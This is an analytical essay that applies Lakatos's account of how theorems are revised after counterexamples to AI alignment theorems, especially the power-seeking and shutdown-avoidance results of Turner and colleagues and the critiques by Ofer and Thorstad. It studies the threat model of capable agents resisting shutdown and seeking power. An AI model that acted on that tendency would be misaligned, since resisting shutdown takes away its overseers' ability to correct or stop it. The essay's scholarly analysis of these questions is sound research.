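# Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation in AI alignment theory: how theorems are revised after counterexamples

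## What a counterexample to an alignment theorem refutes

Take a theorem of the form "every agent that meets conditions A has property B", and suppose its proof is correct. No agent that fails A can refute it, whatever that agent does. Yet critics do produce counterexamples to alignment theorems, and authors do revise the theorems in reply, so the counterexamples must hit something. They can hit the proof, the formal statement, the informal claim (the sentence in ordinary words that people cite the theorem for), or the application of the theorem to a particular system. In a real paper these run together. An invented theorem is small enough to keep them apart:

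> Theorem. An agent chooses once between two buttons. Off ends the run, and On leads to one or more further steps, each with a reward. If the agent presses whichever button brings the larger total reward, it presses On.
>
> Proof. Off adds nothing to the total, while every further step adds something, so On brings more.

Suppose On leads to two steps with rewards 0 and 5. The first step adds nothing, so the last sentence of the proof is false. The agent still presses On, because 5 is more than 0. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) called such a case a local counterexample, one that refutes a step of the proof but may leave the theorem true. The author can correct the sentence to say "the further steps together add something" and leave the theorem as it was.

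If every further step carries a reward of −1, which a designer might choose to hurry a robot out of a maze, then Off brings 0, On brings −1 or less, and the robot presses Off. The robot meets every condition in the theorem but lacks the property, so the formal statement is false. This is a global counterexample, meaning that it refutes the claim itself, so no change to the proof will help. The author has to change the statement, for example by adding the condition that the further rewards sum to more than zero.

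With that condition, the theorem is true and does not apply to the maze robot. But suppose people have been citing the theorem as support for the claim that "capable agents resist shutdown". The robot prefers Off however capable it is, so the claim is false if it is about all capable agents, and correcting the theorem doesn't change that. A single robot doesn't refute the weaker claim that capable agents *often* resist shutdown, but anyone making that claim now needs to explain how common rewards like the robot's are.

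Finally, suppose an engineer trains a neural network with a positive reward at every step and predicts from the theorem that it will press On, but it presses Off. This refutes the engineer's assumption that the network chooses by comparing total rewards, and leaves the theorem intact. The network may never have encountered the buttons in training. If the network is a capable one, its choice also counts against the informal claim. Had it pressed On, the engineer would have learned little, because a network that habitually presses the left-hand button would also press On if that button were on the left.

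So a critic who cites the maze robot and an author who cites the added condition can both be right, and their dispute can continue for some time.

### Four tests for a revision

Adding a condition after a counterexample is easy. Lakatos distinguished several ways of responding to one, and an author could try any of them on the button theorem. Monster-barring saves a claim by redefining its terms, for example by declaring that a penalty is not a "reward". Exception-barring could exempt agents that receive a penalty at every step, but the theorem would still cover an agent that receives −3 and then 1. Strategic withdrawal would restrict the theorem to agents whose every reward is positive, leaving its failure elsewhere unexplained. Lemma-incorporation would mean finding the broken step in the proof and adding it to the theorem as a condition. Monster-adjustment would reinterpret the counterexample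 to agree with the theorem, by insisting that the robot is carrying on with its task by other means when it presses Off.

Several of these produce a true theorem, so truth alone does not rank them. The reasons for ranking them come from Lakatos's imaginary classroom, where a Teacher and his pupils argue over Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, with V, E and F the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Lakatos never drew up a list of tests, but the complaints that his characters make about one another turn into four questions fairly readily:

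1. Does the new condition come from a step of the proof?
2. Can someone check the condition without already knowing whether the conclusion holds?
3. Does the author openly withdraw the wider claim?
4. Does the revision explain the failure, or reach cases that the old version did not?

In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil called Beta gets tired of excluding awkward solids one at a time and retreats to convex polyhedra. The Teacher objects that Beta guessed this domain without using the proof. The proof is to take away one face, stretch the rest flat, divide it into triangles, and remove the triangles one by one. A picture frame won't stretch flat, and a ring-shaped face spoils the division into triangles. The resulting conditions, as Bloor sums them up in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), are that the polyhedron must be topologically equivalent to a sphere and each face must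 be free of holes. Each condition is needed for a particular step of the proof. Currie (1979) identified this use of proofs as Lakatos's central thesis, that proofs help people improve their guesses, quite apart from establishing results.

A cleaner example comes from analysis, and the logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, tells it well. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. Fourier had already described a series that behaves otherwise: sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … has continuous terms, and its sum jumps. In 1826 Abel pointed to this "exception" and withdrew to power series, where he could get definite results. Only in 1847 did Seidel go back to Cauchy's argument. Write sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms and f(x) for the limit. To show that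 f(y) is close to f(x) when y is close to x, one uses

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|.

The middle term is small because sₙ is continuous, and the last is small once n is large. The first is also small for large n, but how large n must be depends on y, and y varies. The argument works if the same n is large enough for every y. Seidel made this a condition of the theorem. Mathematicians now call it uniform convergence, and Fourier's series does not satisfy it. Abel's restriction also gave true theorems, but nobody could have learned from it where Cauchy went wrong.

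Mathematicians have sometimes failed to check a theorem's condition independently of its conclusion, which leaves the theorem true but useless. In Lakatos's dialogue, the pupil Delta keeps redefining "polyhedron" to exclude each new counterexample, and Alpha jokingly suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos's footnotes show that real mathematicians came close to doing this. Schläfli in 1852 rejected the small stellated dodecahedron (12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = −6) because it does not satisfy the equation, and Baltzer proposed in 1860 that the "non-genuine" polyhedra that violate the formula be given some other name.

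The same fault can occur in a proof. The Teacher proposes to remove the triangles "in such a way that" V − E + F does not alter, and the pupil Kappa agrees that in that case V − E + F does not alter. The Teacher then restates the lemma as a real claim, that some order of removal keeps the number constant until the last triangle. Kappa asks how anyone is to find that order. So a condition can avoid circularity and still leave people no way to check it. The sum condition in the button theorem passes both tests, since one can add up a table of rewards without watching the agent. But it only narrowly avoids circularity, because for an agent that compares totals, the condition and the conclusion are the same arithmetic. "Agents that value continued operation press On" would fail outright.

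Openness matters because the sentence people remember can stay the same while its terms are redefined to cover fewer cases. In Lakatos's dialogue, Delta says that *of course* he never meant just any system of polygons. The Teacher could make the same excuse when one of his own lemmas fails, but he refuses because he thinks intellectual honesty forbids quiet changes of position that begin with "I meant". Alpha's complaint applies to alignment theory too: "for all polyhedra" stays unchanged through five definitions, and by the end a daring guess has become a convention. Someone who reads "agents resist shutdown" in an abstract will not see that a definition in the appendix excludes the maze robots.

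Still, an author who answers a counterexample with "I meant" is sometimes right. Bloor points out that Cauchy used "polyhedron" for roughly what mathematicians now call convex polyhedra, and on that usage Euler's formula had no exceptions. The evidence has to come from what the author wrote before the counterexample appeared: the definitions, the examples, and what they took the theorem to show. If the restriction was already in the first version, restating it later doesn't revise the theorem.

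Nineteenth-century textbooks warned students that Euler's formula had exceptions, but Matthiessen complained in 1863, in a passage that Lakatos gives to one of the pupils in his dialogue, that students never learned the real reason for them. The Teacher has a related worry that Beta, by restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, may have excluded many solids for which it holds. Restricting the button theorem to positive rewards has the same problem. It excludes an agent offered −1 and then 5, which presses On like the rest. The sum condition includes that agent and also accounts for the maze robot.

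A good condition is often useful beyond the theorem that produced it. *Proofs and Refutations, Non-classically and Game Theoretically* (Başkent, 2025) reproduces David Corfield's seven-step summary of Lakatos's method, which includes looking for the guilty lemma in the proofs of other theorems and turning the counterexamples into examples of something new. Uniform convergence is one such condition. As Feferman notes, the physicist Stokes arrived at it independently, and mathematicians also need it when they exchange limits and integrals.

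In a clear case of lemma-incorporation, the author openly withdraws the original claim and adds a condition that is checkable, comes from the proof and has explanatory value. Strategic withdrawal is also open, and its condition is usually checkable, but the condition does not come from the proof and explains nothing. Monster-barring fails first on openness, because the author withdraws nothing. The same is true of monster-adjustment, which may add no condition at all, since it changes the description of the case and leaves the theorem alone. When a revision gives mixed results on these criteria, it is better to report the mixture than to force a label on it.

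### A sound revision can still exclude every system of interest

Even a good revision of a theorem does not settle coverage, meaning whether a given trained network satisfies the theorem's conditions, exactly or within a stated error. One of the first counterexamples to Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, was a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F = 4. Lakatos records that Lhuilier and later Hessel both got the idea from mineral collections; Hessel's specimens were cubes of lead sulphide enclosed in translucent calcium fluoride. Restricting the theorem to polyhedra equivalent to a sphere is an exemplary revision, because the restriction comes from the proof, can be checked, is stated openly, and explains why the formula failed. But it excludes these double crystals, so for a collection that contains nothing else, the revised theorem does not give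 the value of V − E + F for any specimen.

Redefining a term to exclude a counterexample can also be harmless. Delta first dodged the nested cubes by defining a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, which turned them into two polyhedra. Lakatos remarks that this definition is popular with topologists. They study polyhedra mainly to learn about surfaces, so they lost nothing they wanted to keep.

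The button theorem assumes that the agent presses whichever button brings the larger total. This condition matters most for coverage, and it was in the theorem before any counterexample. If trained networks pick buttons by learned habits that match the totals only some of the time, the theorem covers no trained network, even though its author has done nothing wrong. The four tests can't detect this because they compare a theorem only with its own earlier version. To show that a theorem covers a machine, someone has to examine the machine or prove a further theorem that tolerates a stated amount of error.

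Adding a condition to a theorem can shrink its domain but never enlarge it. Even if each revision is done well, a series of them may therefore produce a theorem that applies to no trained network.

### Objections to using Lakatos

Feferman admired much in Lakatos but concluded that he "plays only one tune on a single instrument". Large parts of mathematics grew without refutations. Group theory, linear algebra and point-set topology came from finding abstract concepts that organise existing material. Number theorists criticised one another's proofs for two thousand years and never had to revise the concept of a positive integer. Most mathematicians work well away from doubtful foundations and know well enough when they have a proof. Every conjecture Lakatos discusses has the form "for all x, if A(x) then B(x)", whereas mathematicians also prove that particular objects exist, or that one general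 statement implies another.

We can grant most of this. The button theorem has the form that Lakatos dealt with, as does any theorem that says all agents of some kind behave in some way. But one badly behaved agent doesn't refute a theorem that *some* agent accepts shutdown and still does its job, so the classification doesn't apply there. The comparison with the integers helps Lakatos's case in this field more than it hurts it, because "agent", "goal" and "power" are much less clear than "seven". Musgrave and Pigden, whom Başkent quotes, describe watertight deductions as the perhaps temporary end-points of a long debate in which the concepts start out ill-defined. When alignment theorists work inside finished mathematics, their proofs are right or wrong in the ordinary way, and Feferman's picture fits. Lakatos's account is useful when they translate ordinary words into mathematics or interpret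 the results in ordinary words.

Feferman has a sharper point, which is that ordinary logic already accounts for lemma-incorporation. Suppose a proof that A(x) implies B(x) goes through lemmas A₁(x), …, Aₙ(x), and those lemmas turn out not to be enough. One looks for a hidden lemma Aₙ₊₁(x) that closes the gap. If a counterexample satisfies A and violates Aₙ₊₁, one replaces A by a stronger hypothesis, most simply

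A\*(x) = A(x) ∧ Aₙ₊₁(x).

This is correct, and it makes the question about proof steps easier to apply. But the recipe also works with B itself as Aₙ₊₁, which produces a valid theorem that repeats the trick in Alpha's joke definition. Validity alone therefore doesn't distinguish Seidel's revision from Baltzer's. Feferman also objects, fairly, that Lakatos gives no criterion for what counts as an improvement. The four tests are an attempt at a partial one.

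Historians also criticize the book. Koetsier, as quoted by Başkent, calls it a "highly counterfactual rational reconstruction". This is not a serious problem for the tests, because they depend on the Teacher's objections being good, not on mathematicians having behaved as the pupils do.

Another worry is that monster-barring is sometimes the right response. Late in Lakatos's dialogue, the pupil Gamma offers a cylinder as a polyhedron with three faces, two edges and no vertices, so that V − E + F = 1. Most people will sympathise with Delta, who protests. Bloor acknowledges the case for the protest, that stretching the word to cover a cylinder refutes nothing and only makes the word ambiguous, but he rejects it. In his view, people confer the status of counterexample on a thing, much as they confer a knighthood, and the limits on how far a concept can stretch are practical. Drawing on the anthropologist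 Mary Douglas, he links each response to a kind of society. Small, embattled groups bar monsters; large, stable institutions make exceptions and adjustments; competitive, individualistic societies welcome the counterexample. If he is right, a preference for lemma-incorporation might be little more than a preference for one kind of society. But Bloor sees a difficulty for his own theory, since Lakatos's pupils respond in all these ways within the same classroom.

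Lakatos did not think the boundary was natural either. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) quotes the exchange in which Omega longs to discover the secret of "Eulerianness" and Zeta answers that there is no reason to think the term occurred in God's blueprint of the universe.

One can use the tests without deciding between Bloor and his opponents. A theorist who says that "agent" should not include thermostats may well be right, and the tests don't rule that out. The objection is to keeping a theorem's wording after changing what one of its words means. Definitions introduced to exclude a counterexample can also turn out to be good ones. In 1865 Möbius required exactly two faces to meet at every edge, to exclude a pair of tetrahedra joined along an edge, and his definition was still in Hilbert and Cohn-Vossen's geometry textbook a century later. Lakatos was annoyed that such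 books print the definition but leave out the history behind it.

In practice, the most troublesome objection is that the responses are hard to tell apart afterwards. Lakatos credits B. MacLennan with suggesting the distinction between monster-barring and monster-adjustment. Beta, a pupil in Lakatos's dialogue, accepts the monster-barrer's exclusions if their purpose is to find where the formula holds rather than to rescue it, but published work seldom states that purpose. Even Cauchy's theorem, the clean example, has been reclassified. Feferman reports that Lakatos later came to read Cauchy as working with infinitesimals, and argued that the theorem is correct as it stands if x ranges over infinitesimals as well as ordinary numbers. On that reading, no lemma was missing and Fourier's series was never a counterexample. Abraham Robinson, who gave infinitesimals their first coherent theory,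 let x range over ordinary real numbers only and found that he still needed an extra assumption such as uniform convergence. Feferman doubts that Cauchy's notion of the infinitely small was coherent enough for either reading to vindicate him.

So the verdict on a famous episode can depend on what Cauchy's variable ranged over in 1821. Three of the tests depend less on such historical details because they concern the revised theorem as printed, namely where the condition comes from, whether one can check it, and what it explains. The test of openness needs dated texts, so its verdicts should be tentative where those texts provide little evidence. Anyone who wants to program these responses, as Alison Pease did in her computational model, has to specify details that a dialogue can leave vague, such as which definitions may change and what triggers the change.

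Nobody seems to have applied the classification to alignment theorems before, but this claim rests on a single search. The closest result was a comment on *Why Theorems?*, a forum post defending theorem-proving as a way of doing alignment research. The commenter thought that formulating the right theorem would probably be harder than proving it, and added that theorems can rest on imperfect assumptions. Alignment theorists mostly don't use Lakatos's vocabulary for their own revisions, so calling a revision a withdrawal or an incorporated lemma is an interpretation that needs an argument from the text each time.

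## Restricting a theorem to optimal policies: power-seeking

An AI agent can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore argued that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, which he called instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. People cite the paper for the informal claim that most goals give a capable agent a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. The paper changed a great deal between its first draft and its publication in 2021.

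### The theorem and a three-outcome example

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among finitely many states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's score is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, because each step of delay reduces the value of a reward only slightly.

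A policy's visit distribution records how often the policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ · E[e(sₜ)].

Here e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step t and a 0 for every other state, and E averages over chance. Multiplying each entry of f by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's score. The set of all visit distributions from a state s therefore describes what the agent can bring about from s, and it does not depend on the rewards.

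Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to score well from it, over a whole distribution of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the score of an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it already occupies. The factor in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

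In a small example, the agent starts in a state with two actions, Stop and Continue. Stop leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Continue leads to a junction, where the agent can go to either a library or a garden and then stays there forever. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Continue therefore seeks more POWER than Stop.

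That does not make Continue optimal. An agent that gets a reward only in the shutdown state should press Stop. To say what happens for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. They call this set of permutations an orbit. "Most" means that in every orbit, the permutations that strictly favour one action are at least as numerous as those that strictly favour the other. (The formal definition does the same with probability distributions over reward functions.)

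Now let the agent be perfectly patient, so that only the final state matters, and give the three end states the rewards 10, 5 and 0:

| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Stop |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Stop |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Continue |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Continue |

Continuing is optimal in 4 of the 6 permutations, and any three distinct rewards give the same count. The full orbit also shuffles the rewards of the start state and the junction, but a perfectly patient agent ignores those, so the proportion stays at two-thirds. An agent with γ = 0, by contrast, looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the junction and favours each in half of the permutations.

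The proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and the library. If a reward function makes Stop strictly optimal, the swap gives the library the highest reward of the three states, so Continue becomes optimal. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favour Continue as favour Stop.

In larger environments, the argument works if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, relabelled only by swapping states, and if neither set shares states with the agent's remaining outcomes. Shutdown easily meets these conditions because it is a single state that leads nowhere, while the alternative includes all the other places where the agent could settle. In a Pac-Man maze with a ghost to the left, it is optimal for a patient player to go elsewhere under most reward functions, including those unrelated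 to the game's usual score.

The theorem applied only to optimal policies from the beginning, and no counterexample forced this restriction. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and they warned that learned policies are rarely optimal.

### The claim that Turner softened

The first draft contained a different theorem, which connected an option's contribution to POWER with its probability of being optimal. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, two other alignment researchers, spotted a problem with Turner's interpretation of it. Turner explained the problem in a late 2019 forum post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

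Shah suggested the example of a school-leaver who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. Trade school also leaves college open afterwards, so it gives access to all three careers and has more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, then two times out of three the school-leaver should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay it. An appendix to the published paper gives figures for an environment with the same structure, where the action with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3. This refutes the claim that optimal agents head for whichever future states have the most power, and Turner gave up hope of proving it.

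Turner also called one of his results "a bit tautological". Calculating how much POWER an option contributes requires weighting it by the probability that it is optimal, which is what the theorem was meant to predict. The proof was valid, and Turner knew of no error in his other proofs, but nobody could check the theorem's hypothesis without already knowing much of its conclusion. This is a milder case of Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron, because the theorem still gave a bound. A commenter under the post explained that a set of paths that contributes 2K times as much POWER as another must be at least K times as likely to be optimal.

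The published version fixes this with its symmetry condition, which one can check by looking for a relabelled copy on a map of the environment, without computing any optimal policy.

### Ofer's objections

A forum commenter called Ofer argued with Turner at length about later drafts. Ofer accepted that the theorems proved something, but complained that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to find out which environments the theorems covered, while informal summaries about agents with "more options" made their scope sound far wider.

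One of Ofer's counterexamples uses cycles, meaning states where an agent can remain. For example, a car is on a one-way street with five positions, the last of which represents shutdown. At each position, the car can stay or move to the next. Staying keeps all the later positions available, so it preserves more POWER than moving. But when the car is in the first position, the best of the five is ahead of it in 80% of permutations, so for most reward functions a patient agent gives up POWER by moving on.

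Turner replied that the theorems still held. Most optimal agents end up somewhere other than the last position, as his result about final destinations implies. At the first position, one of his results implies that staying has more POWER, and another implies that driving on is optimal for most reward functions. His guarantee that the action with more POWER is also optimal for most reward functions requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of outcomes, and here the car can still reach every position ahead after staying. He agreed that the draft didn't state this principle plainly and needed to. The published paper describes a fork that the guarantee does cover, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and tends to seek POWER.

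Reversible actions fall outside the guarantee for the same reason. If an agent can undo an action, it loses no options, and the two sets of outcomes overlap. Turner and colleagues also prove that two states which can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between b and c. This difference approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. The results therefore concern irreversible choices such as permanent shutdown, not a pause after which an operator always restarts the agent.

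Another exchange led Turner to narrow a claim. A draft had suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, since breaking it reduces the agent's options. Ofer pointed out that swapping "broken" and "intact" throughout the state descriptions turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind has a majority. Turner answered that he had underspecified the claim, and that agents tend not to break the vase *immediately*. The published paper includes the word "immediately", though Ofer disputed the narrower claim too.

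The most damaging objection was that the theorem can fail to apply when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746, and no consequence of the other action has exactly that probability. Then no relabelling can match the two sets of outcomes, so the theorem does not apply. Pac-Man has the same problem if a ghost moves at random. A dead player is in one definite end state, but a living player cannot be certain of reaching any particular end state, because the state includes the ghosts' positions.

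The conclusion itself can fail in such environments, not only the proof. The small case shows this if the paths from the junction are slippery, so that an agent heading for the library lands in the garden one time in ten, and vice versa. The best average reward from continuing is then 0.9 times the larger of the library and garden rewards plus 0.1 times the smaller. With end rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the optimal choices stay the same. With 10, 9.5 and 0, an agent whose shutdown reward is 9.5 should press Stop, because continuing brings 9 on average. Stop is then optimal in 4 of the 6 permutations. If the start and junction rewards are 9.6 and 9.8 and are shuffled too, Stop is still optimal in 64 of the 120 permutations. The agent still has more places to go after Continue, so this is a global counterexample to the summary about "more options". It does not refute the theorem, because the theorem's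 condition fails here.

Turner replied that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He sketched an argument that, for rewards drawn uniformly at random, a small change in the environment should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. This is true of the slippery paths, where uniform draws make Continue optimal with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, about 0.63, compared with 0.67 before. But his theorem covers *every* orbit, and with the noise only a statement about an average still holds. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues still write that their theorems apply to stochastic environments, which is true whenever the symmetry holds. They concede in the discussion that irregular randomness can make the symmetry hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

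Ofer also attacked the choice of states. If every state includes a log of the agent's actions so far, the agent can do just what it could before, but different histories no longer lead to the same state. If the agent also has the same number of actions in every state, the map becomes a tree whose branches all look alike, and no action leads to more options than another. Ofer granted that this fails where an agent can lose its ability to act, as in shutdown. Even so, the count depends partly on how the modeller describes the world.

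### Retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the swapping argument requires only that swapping the rewards changes what the agent does, not that the agent is optimal.

Let θ be any setting that someone can vary in a decision procedure, such as a reward function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure then produces an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

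if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

So whenever a setting favours A, the permuted setting favours B. Counting as before, at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. In the small case, we can swap the shutdown state's reward with the library's or the garden's, so n is 2 and the ratio is 4 to 2. The 2021 paper proved only the majority result and left open whether more symmetry would guarantee a stronger tendency.

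An agent that maximises utility over outcomes is retargetable in this sense, as are an agent that picks its final state at random and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only on a 1. A simple learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one favours the other four actions over any given one by at least 4 to 1. A procedure that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

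Retargetability is a proof-generated concept, meaning one defined by what a proof turned out to need. The restriction to optimal policies was like Beta's restriction to convex polyhedra, safe but narrower than necessary. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with the property the swap relies on, so the theorem now covers random, clumsy and learning agents as well as optimal ones.

The definition requires permutations that work for all the settings in an orbit at once. If φ could vary from one setting to the next, the condition would only restate the conclusion. Some permutation turns any setting in an orbit into any other, so a suitable φ would exist for each setting exactly when enough settings favoured B. Requiring the same permutations for the whole orbit also makes the condition useful, because one can sometimes see that a swap works without listing what the procedure does for each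 setting.

It takes some judgement to tell whether a learning algorithm is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no change of rewards can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms and that each type of item has its own positive reward. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword further on. If the two values are swapped, the algorithm trains a player that leaves to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, since part of what makes an algorithm useful is that people can train it for many tasks. They also suggest, but label as speculation, that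 different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals.

The result also depends on what one permutes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless it climbs down the ladder at once. A decision procedure that is retargetable over the player's first action tends to choose one of the four other actions, and the player dies. A procedure that is retargetable over where the player ends up tends to choose to climb down, and the player survives. The theorem holds in both cases, so predicting what a real system will do requires knowing which kind of retargeting its training allows.

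By this time Turner was more doubtful that optimality described trained systems well. In 2021 he and his colleagues had noted that the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal, and they expected their main conclusions to generalise. The abstract of the 2022 paper states that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes only the milder claim that agents will not be perfectly optimal. A footnote in the paper goes further than either, stating that a reward function may describe a trained agent's goals poorly and citing his essay on why reward is not the optimisation target. If that is right, extending the 2021 theorem to nearly optimal policies would not be enough to cover trained networks.

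### Thorstad's criticisms and the Dreamland problem

Dropping the optimality assumption did not settle every objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but objects to how people use it. He separates three claims that are often made together. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or survival, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

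Thorstad's complaint about *premise shifting* is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already doing something dangerous. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove the further step to agents that accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Their definition of POWER does not close the gap, because an agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, and these might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad is right about this, and Turner and colleagues partly agree, since they say in the published paper's conclusion that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

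The *Dreamland problem* is a more serious objection, because it uses the theorem against its informal claim. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, but within which it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

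Suppose that, in the small case, eight harmless end states replace shutdown, while the library and the garden remain. With ten distinct rewards, the highest falls on a harmless state in 80% of permutations, so the patient agent goes there. The 2022 theorem also gives a majority for the harmless states, with n equal to 4. The eight states amount to shutdown for practical purposes, yet the agent now chooses it in most permutations instead of avoiding it.

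Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat is not durable, since developers could remove it by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Alternatively, they can insist that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the counting argument. If eight similar states count for no more than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence about whether agents will avoid it.

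The best available reply accepts that the sheep-counting states are alike, but counts outcomes that training can distinguish instead of individual states. Turner and Tadepalli take a similar approach when they discuss learning algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge, where they permute the values of types of item, such as keys and swords, and not the values of individual screens. If Dreamland's eight states differ in nothing that training ever rewards, no retraining will move an agent from one to another, so they count as a single outcome. The library and the garden count as separate outcomes if developers train systems for the different jobs done there, and the count is again two to one in favor of continuing. But this reply needs a premise about which differences between outcomes training can make an agent respond to, and neither theorem supplies it. If training treated the library and the garden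 alike as "useful work", the count would be one to one.

A defender can also question whether Dreamland is much of a fix. An agent that retires there at the first opportunity does no work, so developers would adjust its training until it stayed out. The agents they kept would prefer the library or the garden to anything in Dreamland, however large it was, and would have a reason to resist being sent there. This seems a good argument for taking shutdown seriously, but it does not rely on permutations, so it does not support the theorem.

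Thorstad's remaining objection is the *motivational inertness* of permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under shuffled values does not directly predict its behaviour. He suggests that the theorem is most naturally read as a claim about luck, namely that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have turned out otherwise, because most permutations of its values would lead it to resist. He rejects this inference with the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. The fact that these values can be swapped does not mean he could easily have held them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to turn out a criminal.

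Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they expect this to be hard. The disagreement is therefore about training. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could still learn reliably that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. He supports his optimism about language models by asking GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence about what an agent would do with real options, though the permutation count gives no evidence about which values training produces.

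An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises three further objections. The theorems make almost no assumptions about the designers, whose choices we want to know about. They treat agents as clever enough to overthrow humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning. They also consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation, so they leave open how morally better agents would behave.

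### Adding assumptions about training and goals

One way to meet the objection about permutations is to let training rule some of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

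This is closer to what a developer wants to know. If an agent never encountered the library or the garden in training, its training rewards don't determine how it values them, and the two-to-one count could reappear among the goals compatible with its training. But a theorem about which outcomes are "likely" has to assign probabilities to those goals, and Thorstad's objection applies to those probabilities. A network may generalise systematically from its training, so that some compatible goals are far more probable than others. It may also have no goal of the kind the theorem assumes.

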